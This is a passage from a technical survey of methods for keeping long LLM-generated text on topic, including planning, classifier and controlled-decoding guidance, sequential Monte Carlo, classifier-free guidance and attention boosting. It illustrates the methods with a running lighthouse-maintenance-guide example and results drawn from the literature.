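The fairest evidence comes from GPT-5.6 Luna at 10,000 words, because it reasons before answering by default and so could plan internally even in the direct condition. State tracking still reduced contradictions from 8.0 to 6.8 per 10,000 words, a statistically significant difference. The writing quality score barely changed, from 9.23 out of 10 with direct writing to 9.26 with state tracking. This score is the experiment's closest measure of drift, since its criteria are specific to each request and can include relevance. Either the stories rarely left their topic or the judge scored too leniently for the drift to show.

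A poor pipeline can make the writing worse. DOME lowered Luna's writing score to 6.95 and raised its contradictions to 11.4, although it ran on only 20 of the prompts. Li, Yang and colleagues suspect that loosely controlled planning adds noise when the underlying model is strong.

*A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) seems to point the same way. Among seven frameworks, a single call with no outline came first on one measure of writing quality and second on the other. But the writing test had only six samples, and the same DeepSeek model wrote and judged the texts. The frameworks also had to extract outlines from existing texts instead of planning new ones, and several ran with key parts disabled. The study therefore can't show which framework is best or whether outlines help.

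Reaching a target length is a better reason to plan. On the first attempt at a 10,000-word story, Luna came within 20% of the target 74% of the time, and DeepSeek did so only 21% of the time. Wan and Chen did not try direct generation at 20,000 words because the reasoning and the story would barely have fitted within their 32,768-token output limit. Stronger models were available by late 2026 and may need less help at 10,000 words.

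With DeepSeek, a 10,000-word story cost about 2 cents to generate directly and 17 cents with NSTAgent, and a 100,000-word story cost $1.32. For a guide of 10,000 words, a checked outline and a short summary are probably enough. A structured record is worth adding at around 20,000 words, where it began to outperform the summary on both models.

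## Choosing words and passages with a topic score

A topic score is a separate program's estimate of how well a candidate word or passage fits the topic. The decoder favours candidates that score well. Unlike reminders and plans, which change the model's input, this method acts on its output.

### From Bayes' rule to guided words

Classifier guidance reweights the next-token probabilities by a classifier's estimate that the text will have a wanted property. It follows from Bayes' rule. For a candidate token w,

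P(w | text, topic) = P(w | text) · P(topic | text + w) / P(topic | text)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one:

P(w | text, topic) ∝ P(w | text) · P(topic | text + w)

The language model already supplies the first factor, but a classifier has to estimate the second, the probability that the text is on topic with w added.

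Suppose the lighthouse guide so far ends with "When the fog signal failed, the", and we consider only three continuations. The numbers in this example are made up.

| Next word | Model's probability | Share of the three | Early score | Guided share | Late score | Guided share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeper | 0.2 | 33% | 0.5 | 42% | 0.97 | 34% |
| compressor | 0.1 | 17% | 0.8 | 33% | 0.98 | 17% |
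| ship | 0.3 | 50% | 0.2 | 25% | 0.95 | 49% |

With the early scores, the products are 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06. Dividing each by their sum, 0.24, gives the guided shares, and "ship" drops from the most probable word to the least. The late scores hardly change the probabilities, which is a serious problem for long texts.

The classifier must predict a property of the whole text from only its beginning. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), which used this kind of guidance to control the difficulty of a chatbot's language, notes that off-the-shelf classifiers are unsuitable for this reason.

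### FUDGE

The best-known version is FUDGE, short for "future discriminators for generation", which Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, introduced for GPT-2 and other models of that period. It works as follows:

1. Collect complete texts, each with a label for whether it has the property.
2. Cut every text off after each of its tokens, and give each of these beginnings the label of the complete text.
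3. Train a small classifier on the beginnings.
4. During generation, append each of the 200 most probable next tokens to the text in turn and classify the result.
5. Multiply each token's probability by its score, rescale, and sample.

Their topic experiment needed a variation, since they had no texts labelled by topic. They represented each topic by a list of words and trained a predictor to estimate whether a given word would appear later in the text. For a list of N words, they added this to the logit of each candidate:

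(λ/N) · Σⱼ log P(wordⱼ appears later | text + w)

Setting λ = 4 is roughly like asking for any four words from the list. One continuation on the topic of space mentioned "a mysterious ship" that was going to land on Earth. "Earth" was on the list, but "ship" was not. A method that rewarded only the listed words would not have favoured "ship".

GPT-2 Medium generated 420 texts of 80 tokens each, on seven topics. The main measure counted words that were related to the topic but not on its word list, so a method could not score well by repeating the list.

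| Method | Related words per text |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium without guidance | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 Medium fine-tuned for the task | 0.28 |
| Fixed bonus for every listed word | 0.14 |
| PPLM, an earlier guidance method | 0.48 |
| FUDGE | 0.59 |

These counts are low for every method, so the human ratings are more informative. In paired comparisons with the unguided model, people judged 78% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 16% of the unguided model's. In comparisons with PPLM, the figures were 74% for FUDGE and 45% for PPLM. People also rated FUDGE's texts slightly more fluent in both comparisons.

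### PPLM, GeDi and DExperts

Three other methods from 2019 to 2021 pursued the same aim by different means.

At each step, PPLM computes a small change to the model's activations that would make the desired property more likely, then applies it before the model generates the next token. This requires access to the model's weights and is slow. PPLM took a few hours to generate the 420 texts that FUDGE generated in 15 minutes.

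GeDi changes the token probabilities, but uses a small language model in place of a classifier. This model is trained on texts that begin with a topic label. It predicts the next token once under the wanted label and once under the opposite one, and GeDi uses Bayes' rule to turn the two predictions into a topic score for each possible token. Each prediction covers the entire vocabulary, so the two together replace hundreds of classifier calls.

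DExperts uses two extra language models, an "expert" trained on wanted text and an "anti-expert" trained on unwanted text:

P(w) ∝ p_model(w) · (p_expert(w) / p_anti(w))^α

where α sets the strength. For the lighthouse guide, maintenance manuals could train the expert and shipwreck stories the anti-expert. Both would still read the guide so far, so three pages of shipwrecks would presumably make "captain" more probable for the expert too.

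Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, reran 12 older systems on the same prompts and used three classifiers to evaluate the results. GeDi's texts matched the intended topic 84% of the time. PPLM's did so 72% of the time, but they covered only science and technology, the easiest topic for the systems overall. Asking LLaMA2-70B for the topic in a prompt produced a match 56% of the time. GeDi took about 3 seconds per text, PPLM about 12 and LLaMA2 about 2, but the models differed greatly in size.

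These percentages depend heavily on which classifier is used. PPLM's score ranged from 66% to 82% across the three. All three were trained on a collection of news articles also used in GeDi's original evaluation, which may have favoured GeDi. The rerun also disagreed with earlier reports. On one set of prompts, DExperts produced the intended sentiment 50.5% of the time, compared with 95.4% in the original paper. Since guessing would give 50%, the control may not have worked at all in the rerun.

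A current chatbot would probably do much better than LLaMA2 on a short text about a named topic, so the comparison is mostly of historical interest. Newer work keeps the basic formula but changes when and how strongly it applies. For example, *ECO Decoding* (2025) adjusts the strength of the guidance in dialogue according to entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

### Why guidance fades in a long text

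The late scores in the lighthouse example come after ten pages of good maintenance advice. By then the text looks on topic whatever the next word is, so the classifier gives all three candidates nearly the same score. Only the ratios between scores matter, and "compressor" now scores just 1.03 times as high as "ship", down from four times as high early on.

This happens whenever a score approaches 1. Suppose that choosing "compressor" over "ship" always multiplies the odds of being on topic by four:

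| Odds of being on topic after "ship" | Score with "ship" | Score with "compressor" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 0.01 | 0.039 | 3.9 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.9975 | 1.008 |

Guidance is therefore weakest while the text scores as on topic and becomes strong again once it scores as off topic. This is acceptable only if the score drops as soon as the shipwrecks begin. If the classifier scores the whole guide, including the ten pages on maintenance, its score might not fall much until several pages into the shipwrecks.

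In a sense the classifier is right, because one word on page 11 can hardly change whether the guide as a whole is about maintenance. It is better to use a narrower test, for example whether the most recent 200 tokens are about maintenance, or whether the next 200 will be. Yang and Klein did something similar in their topic experiment. Their predictor covered only words still to come, so that the guidance would continue after a text had got on topic.

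Zandie and Mahoor (2021), in *Topical Language Generation using Transformers*, avoided the problem more drastically by scoring each candidate token without using the preceding text. They took the scores from a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, and added γ · log P(topic | w) to the logit of each token w. This score can't fade, but it also doesn't reflect whether the word makes sense at that point.

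I know of no direct test of fading with a topic classifier on a long text.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, which studies scores for the safety and quality of replies. They trained some scorers much as FUDGE does, labelling every partial reply with the reward for the finished reply. The scores varied over the first few tokens and then stayed almost constant.

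To check whether this mattered, they inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple." at different points in a reply and measured how far the scores for those tokens fell below the scores for the other tokens. With a scorer based on Qwen3-1.7B, the drop was 5.2 standard deviations at the start of general conversation replies, but only 1.2 a quarter of the way through and 1.3 at the midpoint. With an alternative training method, which required only the average score across a reply to match the reply's reward, the drop was 2.1 at the start and 4.5 to 4.8 at the three later points tested.

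The flat scores also seem to have made guidance less useful. On general instructions, the average reward was 1.8 without guidance, 3.1 with the FUDGE-style scorer and 5.5 with the alternative.

This fits the derivation, but Hu and colleagues attribute the flatness to the training method, which gives every token in a reply the same target. Accumulated evidence that the text is on topic is a separate possible cause, which their experiment didn't isolate. Both causes could easily affect the same topic scorer.

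### Controlled decoding

Controlled decoding generalises classifier guidance from a yes-or-no property to any score for the finished text, such as a judge's rating of how well a guide meets its goal. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, start from the value V of an unfinished text, which is the average score it would get if the model completed it in the usual way. At each step, they look for the next-token distribution π that maximises

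λ · (average V after the next token − V now) − KL(π ‖ p)

where p is the model's own distribution. The first part rewards tokens that lead to better texts. The KL divergence penalises departures from the model's own predictions, since large departures tend to damage the writing. The number λ sets the balance, and the best distribution is

π(w) ∝ p(w) · exp(λ · V(text + w))

This is the formula for classifier guidance with exp(λV) in place of the classifier's probability.

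A larger λ does not really solve the fading problem, because a setting strong enough for page 30 would leave the model almost no choice on page 1. With the lighthouse scores as values and λ = 10, the early gap of 0.6 between "compressor" and "ship" multiplies their relative probability by about 400, while the late gap of 0.03 multiplies it by 1.35.

In practice V is unknown, so a model called a prefix scorer estimates it. The scorer can be trained as in FUDGE, by letting the language model finish many texts, scoring them, and having the scorer predict the final score from each beginning. Mudgal and colleagues also tried training the scorer to match, for each beginning, the average of its own estimates one token later, with the real score used only at the end of the text. This second method can learn from texts that the language model did not write.

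The scorer can be used tokenwise or blockwise. The tokenwise method reweights each possible next token according to the formula. The blockwise method has the model write K versions of the next block of text, keeps the version with the highest score, and repeats from the end of that block.

The experiments used a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For making replies longer, choosing among 6 versions of each block worked about as well as choosing among 50 complete replies. For helpfulness and harmlessness, tokenwise guidance helped little and blockwise selection helped considerably more, but neither matched choosing among complete replies. Larger blocks generally worked better, up to 32 tokens, the largest size tested. The scorer also worked on a different PaLM 2 model without retraining.

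### Choosing between versions of a section

A block can also be a whole section of the lighthouse guide, about 1,300 tokens. An ordinary judge model can then score each version against the request, so there is no need to train a prefix scorer.

Suppose a guide has ten sections, and each has an 80% chance of staying on topic. The chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If the model writes four versions of each section and a perfect judge picks the best one, a section goes off topic only when all four versions do, which has a probability of 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. The chance that the whole guide stays on topic is then 0.9984¹⁰, or 98%.

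This calculation unrealistically assumes that the versions fail independently and that the judge is never wrong. The four versions share the same outline and preceding pages, so if one version of the fog signal section turns into a shipwreck story, the others probably will too. To model this, we can give each version a 95% chance of staying on topic in eight easy sections and a 20% chance in two hard ones, which keeps the average at 80%. We can also assume that the judge classifies 90% of versions correctly, and that the program picks at random among the versions the judge accepts, or among all four if the judge accepts none.

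| Sections | Judge | Whole guide on topic, one version | Whole guide on topic, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | perfect | 11% | 98% |
| All equally hard | 90% correct | 11% | 74% |
| Eight easy, two hard | perfect | 3% | 35% |
| Eight easy, two hard | 90% correct | 3% | 23% |

Selection helps in every row, but much less than the first row suggests. More versions would not fix the judge's mistakes, so in the second row even an unlimited number would raise 74% only to 76%.

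More versions help with hard sections, but it takes 14 to have a 95% chance of at least one good version. Rewriting the section's aim is probably more efficient, for instance by replacing "Explain why fog signals matter" with "Explain how to test the fog signal each week". A program should also be able to reject all the versions. Simple best-of-four always keeps one, so if that version has drifted off topic into a shipwreck story, the next section continues from it.

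Generating four versions of a 13,000-token guide takes 52,000 output tokens, plus the tokens the judge processes. The four versions of a section can run in parallel, so the wait may not be much longer than for one version.

There is another argument for large blocks. Mudgal and colleagues give an upper bound on how far selection moves the output from the model's own distribution, measured by KL divergence. For each block it is

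ln K − (K − 1)/K

which is 0.64 for K = 4. Ten sections therefore add up to at most 6.4. If the guide were written in blocks of 32 tokens, there would be about 400 of them and the bound would be about 260. Mudgal and colleagues kept to values below 10 because of evidence that larger ones lead to overfitting, where the text suits the scorer rather than the reader. That limit comes from short replies and may not carry over to a long guide, but selecting 400 times does give the scorer's mistakes many more chances to accumulate.

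### Keeping several drafts

Blockwise selection discards every version but one, even when the scores are close. Sequential Monte Carlo methods keep several drafts going, which the literature calls particles. Each draft has a weight, and the procedure repeats four steps:

1. Extend every draft by a token or a block.
2. Multiply each draft's weight by the score of its extension.
3. Rescale the weights to add up to one and compute the effective sample size, 1 / Σ wᵢ².
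4. If this number is too low, draw a new set of drafts from the old ones in proportion to their weights, and make all the weights equal again.

The effective sample size estimates how many drafts still carry substantial weight. With four drafts of equal weight, it is 4. With weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 1.9. If the threshold is 2, the program would resample in the second case, and the new set would contain 2.8 copies of the first draft on average. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) explains that resampling should happen only when necessary because it makes the drafts overly dependent on one another.

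Since each extension has its own score, a scorer that judges only the new block would not fade as the guide grew.

*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) compared FUDGE-style guidance with sequential Monte Carlo, which can keep several drafts at once. Llama 3.1 8B had to use up to six specified grammatical constructions in one turn of a dialogue. FUDGE-style guidance achieved 69% of the targets on average. Sequential Monte Carlo achieved 49% with one draft, 72% with 8 and 78% with 32. Sequential Monte Carlo scored drafts with short programs instead of trained classifiers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping several drafts.

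In a related experiment, however, the same model wrote only 60 words per minute with 32 drafts, slower than the 70 to 90 words per minute that language learners typically read. The average relevance rating also fell slightly, from 4.20 with one draft to 4.02 with 32, which shows that selecting strongly for one property can reduce another a little.

Grammar is easier to score than topic, because a program can check whether a construction is present. A topic score for an unfinished section can mislead. A section that opens with a ship running aground might go on to explain how to inspect the lamp, but a scorer given only the opening would reject it. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a lookahead score for such cases. The model writes several trial continuations of a draft, and their average quality counts towards the draft's score.

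Lookahead takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm uses it only to repair drafts. Resampling often leaves several copies of the same draft. When a copy has a low score, the algorithm rewrites its last few blocks and uses lookahead to decide whether to accept the new version. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B solved 87.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 78.4% of those in MATH500, a mathematics test. The paper did not test whether the method keeps text on topic.

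After a few rounds of resampling in a long guide, all the surviving drafts are likely to be continuations of the same early draft, so they share their first chapters. If one of those chapters is off topic, choosing among the drafts can no longer remove it.

### Steering only at uncertain points

Tokenwise guidance takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to evaluate several candidates at every step. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, with ten candidates and a scorer as large as the model, full guidance took about ten times as much compute as ordinary generation. Their method, sparse junction steering, applies the controlled-decoding formula only where the model's entropy exceeds a threshold.

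Steering between 20% and 80% of tokens usually gave the best results. Steering about 20% was generally enough to match best-of-eight selection, with roughly a quarter of the computation. Steering more tokens sometimes made the results worse, which Hu and colleagues attributed to noise in the scorer and conflict with the model's own predictions. Choosing the tokens by entropy worked better overall than choosing them at random, by position or by attention patterns.

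The tests covered harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty in replies of up to 256 tokens. The idea is plausible for topic because a model is likely to be uncertain after "When the fog signal failed, the", and its choice strongly affects the next page. But Cao and colleagues found that the largest instruction-tuned models have very low entropy, so such a model could turn to shipwrecks without its entropy ever crossing the threshold. Guidance at the start of each paragraph, where new subjects often enter, might work better for topic, but it would need testing.

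### How topic scores go wrong

The crudest failure is keyword stuffing. In Yang and Klein's experiment, the fixed bonus for listed words often made the model repeat the list. Raters gave these texts 2.5 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.2 for FUDGE's. Zandie and Mahoor's token scores are subtler but have a similar weakness. Their physics sample begins sensibly with radio waves but ends with "medium properties formating an interference pattern".

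To counter this, they suggest using a smaller γ, penalizing words already used, and giving no topic bonus to tokens to which the model itself assigns a very low probability. The last seems especially useful because it prevents the score from forcing in a word that doesn't fit the sentence.

Gaming the scorer is harder to prevent, because selection also favors versions that the scorer overrates. Suppose 5% of the versions of a section are romances set in the lamp room, and the scorer rates these above everything else. Best-of-four would pick a romance 19% of the time, and best-of-16 would do so 56% of the time. Extra versions would make the guide worse while raising its scores, and detecting the problem would require a different scorer or a person.

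Such errors are likely, because scorers for unfinished text can be quite weak. Mudgal and colleagues tested their prefix scorers on new pairs of replies, and the scorers identified the one people had preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them.

Finally, the text being generated may be longer than any the scorer was trained on. FUDGE's topic experiment used texts of 80 tokens, and Hu and colleagues trained their scorers on replies of at most 1,024 tokens. The lighthouse guide passes 1,024 tokens before the end of its first section. Scoring only a recent window keeps the input to a length the scorer was trained on, but can leave out the text that shows the passage's purpose. A judge model that compares finished sections can also be given the request and the section's aim, which a small classifier that scores every token usually can't use.

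## Making the model weigh the prompt more heavily

Unlike most small topic classifiers, the language model can interpret the request. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. Attention boosts instead raise the prompt's weight inside the network.

### Amplifying the prompt's effect on each word

For classifier-free guidance, a program runs the model twice at every step on the same continuation, once with the prompt in front and once without it. It then scores each candidate token w:

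log p̂(w) = log p(w | text) + γ · (log p(w | prompt, text) − log p(w | text))

and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. With γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, γ = 1 gives ordinary generation, and a larger γ exaggerates whatever the prompt changes.

Suppose "compressor" and "ship" both have a probability of 0.30 with the lighthouse request in the context. Without the request, "compressor" has 0.10 and "ship" has 0.30. Ordinary generation would pick either word equally often. The formula is equivalent to

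p̂(w) ∝ p(w | prompt, text) · (p(w | prompt, text) / p(w | text))^(γ−1)

At γ = 1.5, "compressor" gets a factor of √(0.30/0.10) = 1.73 and "ship" gets a factor of 1, so "compressor" becomes 1.73 times as likely relative to "ship". At γ = 3, it would be nine times as likely.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets measures how much a word raises the probability that the text came from this prompt. The model thus replaces the separate classifier used in classifier guidance.

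The second run can also use a different prompt, called a negative prompt, instead of none. For the lighthouse guide, it might be "Write a book of stories about lighthouses and shipwrecks". Words common to both kinds of book, such as "fog", would then be largely unaffected, while words typical of maintenance would become more likely and words typical of storytelling less likely.

### Evidence from short answers and system prompts

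The method came from image generation. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models without further training. At γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. But on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, accuracy fell for every model.

These benchmarks barely test whether a model stays on topic, because most of the answers were only one or two tokens long. Some outputs were longer, including solutions to programming exercises, where a little guidance helped but more made the results worse. The smallest code model solved 11.0% of the exercises on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and 8.6% at γ = 2. With 100 attempts per exercise, it solved fewer even at γ = 1.1 than without guidance, probably because guidance made the attempts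 more alike.

Sanchez and colleagues came closer to testing a persistent instruction in a human study that combined 25 system prompts, such as a request for a sad response, with 46 user questions. They used the chatbot's default system prompt as the negative prompt. People compared an answer generated with guidance to one generated without it. At γ = 3, they judged that the guided answer followed the system prompt better in 75% of comparisons, with no loss of relevance to the question. Relevance declined from γ = 4. The 75% could easily be off by several points, because the 611 votes were spread over six settings.

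Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested guidance on more realistic system prompts, adapted from public collections of custom chatbots. They also added a plausibility threshold (α = 0.1), which excludes any token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable token.

The threshold excludes nonsensical tokens that the formula would otherwise boost. Such a token might have a probability of 0.00001 with the prompt and 0.000000001 without it. At γ = 2 its score would be 0.1, while a sensible token with a probability of 0.30 in both runs would score 0.30. Guidance would make the nonsensical token a third as likely as the sensible one. With α = 0.1 and a top probability of 0.30, the threshold excludes any token with a probability below 0.03. In practice, it brought only modest gains.

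The table gives the percentage of tests passed by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and by a version that Mu and colleagues trained further to follow system prompts. The guided figures are the best from ten settings of γ between 1.1 and 2, so they somewhat overstate how well guidance works.

| Test | Original model | With guidance | Further-trained model | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten requests, many in conflict with the system prompt | 51.9 | 57.7 | 66.5 | 68.2 |
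| Distracting examples of unrelated tasks | 63.3 | 78.8 | 81.3 | 83.9 |
| Precise instructions in the system prompt | 66.6 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

The distractor test is the most relevant to drift. Its contexts contained 5, 10 or 20 examples of role-play or translation, which drew the model away from its assigned task much as shipwreck stories can draw a guide off the topic of maintenance. Both runs included these examples, so subtracting one run's prediction from the other's removes part of their influence. But further training helped more than guidance did, and adding guidance after that training helped little. Current chatbots have had far more training of this kind than Llama 3.1 8B, so guidance may help them less too.

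### When both runs read the same long text

After ten pages, the two runs differ only in a short prompt at the beginning. If their predictions have become nearly the same, there is little difference left to amplify. Suppose "compressor" now has a probability of 0.30 with the request and 0.28 without it, while "ship" still has a probability of 0.30 in both. At γ = 1.5, "compressor" becomes only 1.04 times as likely as "ship". Restoring the earlier advantage of 1.73 would require a γ of about 9, which would also amplify every accidental difference between the runs.

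Whether this convergence is harmful depends on its cause. We can see why by extending the earlier made-up example, in which the request makes a maintenance guide 1,000 times as likely as a storybook and each shipwreck sentence doubles the odds of the storybook. Without the request, the two start out equally likely. The word "captain" has a probability of 30% in a storybook and 3% in a guide.

| Shipwreck sentences so far | "captain" with the request | "captain" without it | Factor applied at γ = 1.5 |
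|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 16.5% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 3.8% | 29.2% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 16.7% | 30.0% | 0.75 |
| 15 | 29.2% | 30.0% | 0.99 |
| 20 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 1.00 |

Guidance has the most effect early in the digression, when the model already predicts storybook text without the request but not with it. After 15 sentences about the shipwreck, the model predicts storybook text either way, so guidance has almost no effect.

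The two runs would also make similar predictions after ten pages of good maintenance advice, since the text alone would show that it was a guide, but this would be harmless. If sentences about the shipwreck then began to accumulate, the run without the request would start predicting a storybook before the other run did, and guidance would take effect again.

Guidance would work less well if the model had stopped using the request. If dilution had reduced the request's influence from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 2, guidance at γ = 1.5 would cut the score of "captain" by at most about 16%, even at the start of a digression.

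The nearest measurements of convergence are indirect. Marklová and colleagues found that the gap between predictions under two different prompts, which guidance with a negative prompt amplifies, shrinks as the text grows. Xiang found a similar decline in the model's internal state. But both studies compared two prompts rather than a prompt with no prompt, and neither applied guidance. Anyone already using guidance could easily measure the gap directly, because the program computes both sets of probabilities at every step. If their KL divergence stays near zero for a whole page, guidance is having almost no effect on that page.

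### Split-softmax and a comparison of three remedies

Li and colleagues tested guidance in long conversations, against repetition of the system prompt and a method of their own called split-softmax. Split-softmax changes the attention weights directly. If the prompt has a share π of the attention in some head, the method replaces it with

π′ = πᵏ

where k lies between 0 and 1. It then shrinks the weights of all other tokens so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 25% becomes 50%, and a share of 1% becomes 10%. The boost is therefore proportionally largest where the prompt has lost the most attention. Within the prompt, and within the rest of the text, the tokens keep their weights relative to one another.

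Any of the three remedies can look effective when applied strongly enough to ruin the model in other ways. Li and colleagues therefore also measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, asking the questions in the fourth turn of a conversation. They compared the remedies at settings that reduced accuracy by about the same amount. They tested LLaMA2-chat-70B on conversations that combined five system prompts in 20 ordered pairs.

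For a given loss of accuracy, split-softmax achieved compliance equal to or better than that of classifier-free guidance and prompt repetition. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but not in longer conversations. Split-softmax did better than repetition in early rounds and worse in later ones, but repetition lengthens the context.

Guidance worked well early on but less well later, as convergence would predict. This doesn't prove that convergence was the cause, since the other speaker's messages also changed what the model was responding to. For a long guide, how the methods ranked in the later rounds probably matters most, and the simplest remedy worked best in those rounds.

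Mu and colleagues later tested split-softmax on their own benchmarks, including versions that changed only some of the middle layers, and saw little improvement from any version. Many of their tests were short exchanges in which the user and the system prompt conflicted. Dilution is less of a problem in short exchanges, so the result does not rule out a benefit in long texts. But it makes the original finding, which came from five system prompts and one model, look less general.

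### Cancelling the dilution

Adding a constant B to an attention score multiplies that token's weight by e^B before the softmax rescales everything. Xiang used this to offset dilution. When the model processes position q, the method adds

s · log((q + 1) / P)

to the scores of the prompt tokens, where P is the length of the prompt and s sets the strength. The first token is left out. Under uniform attention, s = 1 cancels the dilution almost exactly, because each prompt token's weight grows as fast as the text does.

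The table compares this with split-softmax and with a constant boost that multiplies prompt weights by five. The comparison assumes a 200-token prompt and attention that would otherwise be uniform, and ignores the exception for the first token.

| Prompt's share of attention | 2,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boost | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Constant boost, × 5 | 36% | 9% | 5% |
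| Xiang's boost, s = 0.5 | 26% | 13% | 9% |
| Xiang's boost, s = 1 | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| Split-softmax, k = 0.5 | 32% | 14% | 10% |

Giving half of all attention to 200 tokens worsens the model's predictions. Xiang measured this in Pythia-160m as perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. At s = 0.5, perplexity rose by 2.6%, and the decay exponent for the prompt's influence in the last measured layer fell from 0.65 to 0.48. At s = 1, the exponent fell to 0.25, but perplexity rose by 16.1%. A version with a separately fitted strength for every attention head raised perplexity by at least 140%, which makes it unusable for writing.

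As a control, Xiang boosted attention to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation instead of the prompt. At s = 0.5, this lowered the exponent only to 0.63, so the benefit came mainly from attending to the prompt rather than from disturbing attention in general.

The perplexity figures come from Wikipedia passages unrelated to the prompts, where extra attention to the prompt could only make the model's predictions worse. Perplexity might well rise less for a lighthouse guide, which is closely related to its request. In a preliminary run on text the model had written from the prompt, perplexity at s = 0.5 rose by only 1.3%.

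### An instruction that lasts, and one that leaks

The behavioural tests used the system prompt "answer only in French" and small Qwen2.5 models tuned to follow instructions. In single replies of 2,048 tokens, the 0.5-billion-parameter model stayed entirely in French 31% of the time without a boost and 94% of the time at s = 0.5. The 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 84% without a boost to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost. A constant boost of the same average strength worked equally well.

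The result shows that more attention to an instruction can keep a model following it for 2,000 tokens, but not that the boost has to grow with the text. Up to that length, a constant boost and a growing one don't differ much, but the table suggests that they would at 20,000 tokens, where a constant boost has lost most of its effect. The replies were only about a sixth as long as the lighthouse guide, and the boost might help less with keeping to a topic than with keeping to a language.

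In a test closer to writing a book, the larger model wrote a story over eight turns, with a user asking in English for the next chapter each time. Each condition had 32 conversations.

| Boost | Conversations entirely in French |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Growing, s = 0.1 | 84% |
| Constant, same average as s = 0.1 | 84% |
| Growing, s = 0.25 | 91% |
| Constant, same average as s = 0.25 | 88% |

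The full range, from 78% to 91%, is a difference of four conversations out of 32, and Xiang describes the differences as trends. The growing boost again had no clear advantage over the constant one.

Boosting also made the model write about the instruction itself. For the larger model, the share of long single replies whose second half discussed the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. A guide generated with boosting might similarly keep repeating that it will teach a new keeper to service the lamp, and each repetition would raise its topic score.

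Part of this was an artefact of the test, which made the model keep writing up to a fixed length. Much of the leaked text was filler after the story had ended. In the eight-turn conversations, where each reply could end naturally, most of the extra leakage came in the first reply, and leakage in the later turns was no higher than without a boost. A program should therefore let the model end each section naturally.

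### Later methods for steering attention

Most later work concerns which heads to change and by how much. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, compared three approaches:

- PASTA, from 2023, reduces the weight of everything outside the instruction in selected heads. Multiplying all other weights by 0.2 has the same effect as multiplying the instruction's by five, so this is a constant boost that applies only to some heads.
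- SpotLight, which Venkateswaran and Contractor introduced in 2025, acts on all heads whenever the instruction's share falls below a target.
- InstaBoost, their own method, adds the same constant to the instruction's scores in every head and layer.

SpotLight seems well suited to long texts because its boost grows as the instruction's share of attention shrinks. In Guardieiro and colleagues' version, it adds log(target/share) to the instruction's attention scores, which leaves the share somewhat below the target after the softmax. With a target of 30%, a share of 2% rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.98), or about 23%. A share of 1% also rises to about 23%, so the resulting share hardly depends on the length of the text.

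But the guaranteed share of attention can be too large. A model that attends to the instruction at the expense of the user's question may follow the instruction but answer the wrong question. Guardieiro and colleagues call this over-focus and report that SpotLight's answers became less relevant. In a long guide, over-focus could take attention away from earlier sections, and the model might explain the lamp again.

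Their theory treats the context as a set of rules competing to determine the next step. If m instruction rules and k rules from the rest of the context apply, boosting the instruction makes it harder to override by a factor of roughly

(m · e^B + k) / (m + k)

With one instruction rule and one competing rule, a tenfold boost gives a factor of 11/2 = 5.5. With 100 competing rules, the factor falls to 110/101, or about 1.09. This suggests why a boost that works on a short prompt might fail after a hundred sentences about shipwrecks, although a real transformer is not a list of rules. A larger boost would help, but it would also suppress text the model still needs.

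In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 15 tasks, InstaBoost matched or beat prompting, PASTA, SpotLight and several methods that steer activations. The tasks covered emotions, personas, safety, truthfulness and question answering, so InstaBoost might still fail to keep a 30-page guide on topic.

*PRISM-Delta* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's internal vectors in contexts where a highlighted passage is relevant with those where it isn't, and looks for the directions that distinguish the two. During generation, the method rescales these directions in the keys of the highlighted tokens, which changes how strongly later tokens attend to those tokens. A variant also changes the values, and so the content that attention passes on. Each attention head gets its own weight, so a slightly useful head still contributes a little.

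The best strength setting for the keys ranged from −0.30 to 6.0 across five models and three tasks: predicting a person's occupation from a biography, resolving conflicts between the prompt and the model's knowledge, and rewriting pronouns. Anyone using the method on a lighthouse guide would therefore have to tune it for that purpose. The published example commands allow at most 64 new tokens, about a paragraph.

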